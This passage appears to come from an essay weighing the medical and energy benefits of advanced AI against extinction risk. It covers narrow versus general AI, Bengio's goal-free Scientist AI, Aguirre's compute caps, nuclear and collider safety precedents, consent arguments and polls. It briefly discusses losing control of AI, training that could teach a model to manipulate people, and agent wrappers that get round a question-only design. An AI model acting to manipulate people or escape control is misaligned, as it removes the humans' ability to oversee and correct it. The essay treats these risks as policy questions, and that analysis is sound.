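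The losses in medicine would be far larger. Suppose treatments made possible by advanced AI would prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year and give each of these people ten more years. During an 11-month delay, 28 million people would then miss treatment and lose a total of 280 million years of life. Slow clinical trials would postpone this loss but not reduce it much. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone would get the treatments at once. It also assumes that there would be no advanced AI during the delay, while pacing would leave existing models in use and trials under way.

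A percentage point of extinction risk means 83 million deaths on average, so a delay that results in 28 million deaths is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about a third of a point. If we count years of life instead, a cut of less than a tenth of a point would be enough, since the average person has about 40 years left.

Gan interprets the AI Futures Project as guessing that a one-year pause would cut the risk of losing control of AI by 35 percentage points. Even if the true reduction were a fiftieth of that, the pause could be expected to save more lives than it lost, assuming that losing control meant extinction. But someone who puts the total risk at 0.05% should reject the pause, because it could not reduce the risk by more than that.

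## Comparing narrow and general AI as routes to the same gains

One way to lower the risk is pacing, which means building the same kind of AI more slowly. Another is to pursue the gains with a safer kind of AI. If the safer AI would deliver a cure or a fusion plant nearly as soon, the time advanced AI saves is the only benefit to weigh against its extra danger.

Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose a cure needs 20 more years of ordinary research and then seven years of trials. The tenfold speed-up in the table is Amodei's estimate for biology, and the twofold and fourfold ones are only illustrations.

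| Route | Research | Cure reaches patients after | Deaths that advanced AI would have prevented | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research | 20 years | 27 years | 180 million | 2.2% |
| Narrow AI, twice as fast | 10 years | 17 years | 80 million | 1.0% |
| Today's general models, four times as fast | 5 years | 12 years | 30 million | 0.4% |
| Advanced AI, ten times as fast | 2 years | 9 years | – | – |

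If every death counts equally, the last column also gives the highest extra risk of extinction worth accepting. It is 2.2 percentage points if the alternative is ordinary research, but only 0.4 if the alternative is today's general models. If advanced AI prevented half of all deaths instead of those from cancer, each figure would be about three times as high. The table assumes that advanced AI is available now, and any wait for it narrows the gap.

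For fusion the gap is much smaller. In the earlier example of a 20-year programme, AI that speeds up computation and design fourfold saves six years, and a tenfold speedup saves 7.2 years. On the main MIT estimate of fusion's value, the extra 1.2 years would justify an extinction risk of about 1 in 64,000.

### What each kind of system has done

AlphaFold is the best example of what narrow AI can do. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold's designers trained a neural network on more than 100,000 shapes that experimenters had found. Given a new protein, the program compares its sequence with related sequences from other species. Two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many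 such clues into a three-dimensional structure and gives a confidence score for each part. Google DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

This worked because biologists had spent 50 years building a public collection of correct answers, and because a computer can easily score a predicted shape against a measured one. The learned plasma controllers had similar advantages, since one had a simulator and the other had years of experimental records. Research on ageing and on reactor walls lacks such data. Advanced AI would lack it too, but might be better at deciding which experiments to run.

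Claude, a general model, worked with the mathematician Levent Alpöge on the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. General models also found the exact solutions that followed the refutation of Grad's conjecture, and ran the search that identified the CRISPR-like enzyme system. Nobody built a special system for any of these tasks, which required reading the literature, writing code and combining ideas from different fields. AlphaFold can't do that. Narrow AI has done most of the work closest to building a power plant, while general models have supplied most of the unexpected ideas. The division is less clear in medicine, because MAI-DxO's diagnoses come mainly from a general model.

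### Head-to-head tests

In direct comparisons, general models usually beat one kind of specialised model, language models with extra training on scientific material. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) found this on tests of scientific knowledge and, by a wider margin, logic. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, found that strong general models gave the most correct answers about astronomy. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning from images of experimental evidence, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised ones averaged 25.0%.

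Size may explain much of this. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a very large science model that also has broad general abilities. Its developers compared it with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. The larger model scored 78.14 against 2.57 on a protein fluorescence test, and 72.70 against 19.79 on an enzyme function test.

Programs built for one kind of data, such as AlphaFold, do much better against general models. *NatureBench* (2026) tests general models against methods that specialists published in Nature-family journals. It turns 90 papers into tasks, hides the published methods, and gives each AI agent four hours per task and no web search. The best of the 12 agents, running Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%. It matched or beat 56.2% of the results in protein biology but only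 21.4% in biomedical modelling.

The time limit probably held the agents back. Even with the original papers to copy, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced only 30 of the 90 results. Newer systems should also do better. *MLExpert* (2026) reports that extra training raised a small general model's match rate on NatureBench Lite from 40% to 70%.

In 45.5% of their valid successes, the NatureBench agents, which are general models, turned the scientific problem into a familiar prediction task and trained an ordinary, narrow model to solve it.

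Two other projects show that specialised components still help. *S1-Omni* (2026) combines a language model trained on scientific data with separate modules for outputs such as protein structures. Its developers report that it beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16 of 18 tests of how drugs behave in the body. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a general language model to produce protein structures with the help of a specialised folding module. The model did less well on long proteins, and its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.4% to 70.3%.

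General models can also operate specialised tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) found that most of the leading models it tested were only partly competent at using protein design tools. They were good at finding information and choosing tools, but often failed to run them. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), the specialised design models cost almost nothing to run compared with the general models.

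These results suggest that predicting from large datasets doesn't require advanced AI. They are less informative about open-ended research, where advanced AI would presumably have its largest advantage.

### Scientist AI

Yudkowsky and Soares support narrow AI for medical research, but Yudkowsky urges people to avoid anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer. That standard would allow a successor to AlphaFold but rule out stronger general models, no matter how useful they were to doctors. It would presumably also rule out narrow AI that designs better AI chips.

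Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks a general system could be safe if it had no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it combines intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to answer questions with probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer the questions. It would treat a published claim as evidence that somebody made the claim, then estimate separately whether the claim is true.

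To help with research, it would suggest the experiments likely to teach scientists the most:

information gain = uncertainty before the experiment − average uncertainty after it

If two theories of a disease are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. An experiment provides no information if both theories predict the same result, and the full bit if it is certain to rule out one of them. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data.

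The design excludes any training that rewards an AI for the effects of its answers on the world, since that could teach it to manipulate people. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and the training would not reward that coordination. But they have no finished algorithm for separating claims from facts. The proof also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that use the system as a component.

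According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will initially monitor other AI systems, so it may be some time before anyone can compare Scientist AI with existing models as a research tool.

### Keep the Future Human

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes legal limits on AI. He argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these traits or has it only to a limited degree. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions can be general and capable but passive.

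Under Aguirre's proposal, governments would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the speed of a running system at 10²⁰ operations a second. A system running at that speed would reach the cap on total computation in about four months. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through advanced AI chips, because few companies make them. The chips could block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless their permission is regularly renewed.

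Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. They could avoid this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Developers would also need a licence for the most capable systems, which they could get only by demonstrating safety before building them.

Aguirre expects Tool AI to provide almost everything people want from AI. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until it could build advanced AI safely. That is a good argument about fusion, but many patients would die during a long wait for cures.

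### Objections to the safer routes

People using narrow tools still have to choose the questions, run the experiments and interpret the results. If that work takes up half of a research project's time, even instant tools can only double the project's speed, which is the pace the table assumes for narrow AI. Advanced AI that did nine-tenths of the work instantly would make the project ten times as fast. The case for advanced AI in medicine therefore depends heavily on how much of the work only people or advanced AI can do.

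A scientific tool can also be dangerous without having goals. Bengio and his co-authors warn that people could use Scientist AI to design weapons. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* concludes that current general models can already make protein design easier for people without much expertise. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. The safer routes therefore carry some risk, which a fair comparison subtracts from the risk of advanced AI.

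Someone could also turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having other software carry out the answers. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge this and propose using a second Scientist AI to block dangerous answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organisation is itself working on agentic versions. This problem hardly arises with AlphaFold, which can predict protein shapes but can't plan a series of actions.

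Limits on computing power become weaker over time. Aguirre cites evidence that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year. If that applied to general AI, a system that needs 100 times his limit today would fit under it in about five years. Extra training can also strengthen small models. *MLExpert* reports that it nearly doubled one small model's rate of medal-winning results on a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, from 37.9% to 72.7%, which put it level with much larger models. Aguirre accepts that the limits would have to change and might eventually stop working, but he thinks they would provide valuable time.

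### Stopping at today's models

One compromise is to keep using today's general models for science while holding back stronger ones. Bengio wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI and focus on using AI safely, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Stopping at today's models answers the objection that general models can do things narrow ones can't, because the general models behind the recent proofs already exist. Scientists have had little time to use them, and better laboratory tools could make research more productive without more capable models. In the cancer example, stopping here would save 15 of the 18 years that advanced AI would save, provided that today's models make research four times as fast, which nobody has measured.

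Stopping at present models would not remove the existing danger. Aguirre judged AI tools no more powerful than the best systems of early 2025 "probably manageable", but today's models are much stronger. The attack on Hugging Face showed that large groups of agents can already do serious damage. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a present model. Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture came from an internal model, which a rule allowing only released models might exclude. A rule that covered only large training runs would miss the kind of improvement *MLExpert* describes.

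The date of the stop matters too. If companies had stopped in March 2025, when Aguirre published his essay, scientists would still have AlphaFold and the plasma controllers, but they would probably not have the mathematical proofs of 2026. A stop now might prevent discoveries that are just as hard to foresee. So far, though, few practical benefits have come from the discoveries that an earlier stop would have prevented.

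Governments can expand narrow AI without waiting for an agreement to stop building advanced AI. Universities and government institutions already produce most AI models for science, while companies dominate general-purpose AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Aguirre suggests that the US Department of Energy and the country's main science and health research agencies run a national programme of AI for science. Such a programme could bring many of the benefits sooner, but it would not by itself prevent companies from building advanced AI.

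## Precedents and polls: who may accept the risk

Even if narrow AI delivered many of the gains, someone would still have to decide whether the remaining gains are worth the risk to everyone. Physicists have faced this kind of decision, in secret during the Second World War and in public half a century later.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb fused enough of them, the heat might spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago part of the bomb project. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalls in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023).

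The safety argument compares the energy that burning air gains from fusion with the energy it loses as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. In a report dated August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller showed that the losses were always larger, even when they deliberately exaggerated the danger. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reproduces, says that the ratio of losses to gains fell as low as 1.6, but only at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than the air could get from any bomb the physicists were considering. The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

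The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this ending eerily similar to OpenAI's safety discussion of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, called for more research, and released it. But the 1946 report came a year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, so it doesn't show how sure the physicists were on the day of the test. Wellerstein guesses on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that their earlier reasoning was similar. He also quotes an October 1945 letter in which Teller says the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Bethe said he had no doubts. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world, which annoyed General Leslie Groves until he decided the joke had calmed people's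 nerves.

The best-known number in this story is Compton's threshold of three in a million. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The day Oppenheimer feared he might blow up the world* gives the same threshold, while Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. No known calculation produced either figure. Bethe thought Compton had made up the three in a million "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so he may have considered a risk of that size acceptable.

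About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 deaths on average, roughly as many as the war caused every six hours. Someone who thought the bomb would shorten the war could have defended taking that risk. The original reason for haste was the fear of a German bomb. The pressure continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the test, partly because President Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam.

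In 1979, two scientists at Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a runaway fusion reaction. Even igniting oceans with 20 times as much deuterium as ours would take a 20-million-megaton bomb. The actual risk in 1945 was zero, but only a small, secret group had any say in whether to take what looked like a risk.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, as it was about to start, newspapers reported fears that it could destroy the Earth. RHIC's safety reviewers paid most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it consumed the planet. Jaffe, Busza and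 colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gave theoretical reasons to think that such strangelets don't exist and that RHIC couldn't make them if they did.

They also pointed out that nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter and with each other for billions of years. One fear was that a violent collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, and that the change would spread at the speed of light. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough for us to have felt the effects, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹. The risk from RHIC is therefore at most about:

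2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon would send any new strangelet forward so fast that it would probably break up in its next collision. A head-on collision between two beams could leave a strangelet almost at rest, free to grow. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, which limits the risk to about two in a billion for each year of running RHIC. The three physicists concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

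CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008 after a similar review. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that cosmic-ray collisions had already matched 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. The main fear this time was microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once, but nobody has observed this. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that an earlier CERN review had relied on such evaporation. The 2008 review added that cosmic rays would have made the same black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and those stars still exist.

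### How small the risk would have to be

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought the physicists had misjudged what their own numbers meant. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he multiplied the upper limits on the risk by the number of people alive. The limit from exploding stars, over RHIC's planned ten years, gives:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 billion = 120 deaths

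Kent argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so a risk with the same expected number of deaths should be unacceptable too. The most cautious limit from the Brookhaven review allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version, the reviewers called a limit of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase they removed after Kent complained. The claim about 500 million years was also wrong, because if the risk were as high as the limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

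These are upper limits, not estimates. Kent accepted that the true risk was probably zero, but objected that the limits alone were too weak to reassure anyone. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) stresses that mistakes in the safety papers don't mean RHIC was dangerous.

To find a better standard, he looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which capped the risk of killing a handful of people at about one in a million per year. Scaled up to the whole population, that limit becomes about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²².

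Álvaro de Rújula, who worked on the limit from exploding stars, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others proposed an "asteroid test", which permits any new risk smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. He conceded that his limits might be too strict if an experiment brought large benefits, but said its supporters should then argue openly that the benefits justify the risk. He also wanted people with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and society to agree on acceptable limits well in advance.

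### When the calculation itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a further problem. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the real risk is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw. CERN's Michelangelo Mangano once put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but nobody can be that sure that an argument is right.

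Experts make mistakes even when a great deal is at stake. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. RHIC's safety case also had a gap. Its reviewers took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, five years after RHIC began running, and still found the risk to be less than 10⁻¹² a year.

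Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC report shouldn't be the last word on the collider's safety. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15% to keep the average number of deaths under 1,000. That seems too harsh on the LHC, since a flaw in the argument wouldn't create a way for the machine to destroy the planet. But they were right that it is safer to rely on separate arguments than on one very precise one. They also answered the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way that a pencil could end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

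### How AI differs

The figures below come from different kinds of judgement. The last column multiplies each probability by today's population of 8.3 billion.

| Figure | Kind | Probability | Deaths on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent's limit | Highest acceptable risk | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | One every 120,000 years |
| RHIC, from exploding stars | Upper limit over ten years | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 170 |
| Compton's reported threshold | Highest acceptable risk | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 25,000 |
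| Superforecasters on AI, 2022 | Estimate to 2100 | 0.38% | 32 million |
| A 10% risk from AI | Illustration | 10% | 830 million |

The superforecasters' estimate is more than 1,000 times Compton's threshold, and a 10% risk is over 30,000 times as high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the objection about tiny probabilities, known as "Pascal's mugging", is therefore irrelevant to AI.

AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because we know of no other planets where superintelligence was built and we could check whether the inhabitants survived. Developers have to rely on tests of weaker systems and on arguments that are less secure than nuclear physics. Suppose a company's safety case puts the risk from a new model at one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the case has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 5% if it did, the overall risk is about 0.5%. The same reasoning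 weakens the most pessimistic arguments. Someone who calculates a 99% risk, but sees a 20% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true risk is 10%, should put the risk at about 81%.

The potential benefits are much larger too. A collider offers knowledge, while advanced AI might save about as many lives as it puts at risk. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a cure that came eight years sooner would save about 80 million lives, roughly the number that a 1% risk of extinction would take on average. Kent's limit can't be applied unchanged to a technology with benefits like these, but his demand that people with no stake in the project set limits in advance is just as reasonable for AI.

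### Häggström's argument from consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks Sam Altman has an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe from a new AI model, billions of lives are at stake, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked first. He grants that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes.

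He takes the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for continued AI development. Aaronson's is 2%, because he hopes that AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own but thinks the present risk is well above it. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 of them:

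1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

Doctors need a patient's informed consent. Häggström accepts that nobody could get consent from eight billion people, and that giving each of them a veto would stop almost every large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

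A majority vote is a weaker standard than consent, because the people who lose the vote still face the danger. Children couldn't vote, and the result might depend on how many poor people took part, since they may have more to gain. But democracies already make decisions about war and nuclear weapons this way, and a vote would give the public far more say than it has now.

Another reply, which Decker makes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that people endanger each other all the time, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu. He concludes that putting others at risk can't settle the matter, and that the argument has to be about the size of the risk. He is right that some imposed risks are acceptable. But drivers follow rules made by elected governments, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and a crash doesn't cause human extinction. About 1 in 8,500 Americans dies on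 the roads each year, and almost no American would get into a car that had a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth.

Häggström's hardest objection to answer is that refusing to build advanced AI also leads to deaths, and people with incurable diseases haven't agreed to wait. A company that chooses not to build it can reply that declining to invent a cure isn't killing the patient. But a government that bans advanced AI also stops others from trying to help, so patients have a fair complaint against it. Their complaint has limits, though, because patients can't accept a risk of death on behalf of other people. A dying person can volunteer for a dangerous drug because the danger falls mainly on that person.

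So neither side can claim everyone's consent, and someone will be worse off whichever choice is made. One advantage of a vote to wait is that people can vote again a year later.

### What polls have found

In a 2025 poll of US adults, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" AI development and 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The institute, which campaigns for such limits, also cites an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll in which 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

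Many Americans also expect great benefits from AI. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 US adults how likely various outcomes were. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 60% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become advanced enough to help with problems "like curing cancer and stopping climate change". It also reports that 64% thought AI was likely to become able to do any intellectual task a human can, while 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a quarter of respondents must have thought both were likely. The two views don't quite contradict each other, but the overlap suggests that many people didn't have a settled picture of what AI will become.

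American opinion of AI has become less favourable. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* reports polls that asked Americans to choose between two statements. Between 2020 and 2026, the share who chose AI's "tremendous potential" to improve life fell from about 52% to 43%, while the share who chose its "significant risks" rose from about 33% to 49%. The examples of risks were job losses, lost privacy and misuse of data, so this change is weak evidence about fear of extinction.

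*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll that did ask about extinction. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can worry about extinction and still put the cost of living and health care first. The poll was also taken before September, when millions of people learned that AI researchers themselves discuss extinction risks of 10% or 20%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes.

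### Asking people about the trade

Unlike those questions, the one on Adam Kruger's website *Should we build ASI?* asks people to weigh a cure against a risk of extinction. Visitors vote on whether to build a superintelligence with a 90% chance of curing all diseases and making everyone richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Anyone can vote, so the result can't represent the public. The poll also doesn't offer waiting as an option, so a "no" could mean "never" or "not until it's safer".

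Still, this sort of question would be useful in a proper poll. By Bostrom's go/no-go rule, anyone who cares only about living longer should vote yes. If most people voted no, that would mean they either rejected the question's assumptions or cared about more than their own lives.

In the study that Bostrom cites, most of the elderly hospital patients would give up very little of their remaining time for excellent health. This is some evidence against the idea that old and ill people would gamble almost anything for a cure. It doesn't show whether they would accept a risk to everyone, because they were trading only their own time.

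Hypothetical questions are better at showing which way people lean than at finding the exact level of risk they would accept. Most people have never had to compare a 1% chance of extinction with a 0.01% chance, and a careless answer has no consequences for them. Wording matters even to specialists. One AI researcher regretted taking part in an expert survey because its question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The phrase "until proven safe" in the poll on a pause is a similar problem, because it makes a pause sound harmless. Support might fall if the question mentioned that some patients would die waiting, or rise if it included Amodei's estimate of the risk.

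The polls therefore can't show that the public would accept a 2% risk and refuse a 5% one. But they make it hard for AI companies to claim that the public has quietly agreed to rapid development, at least in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.
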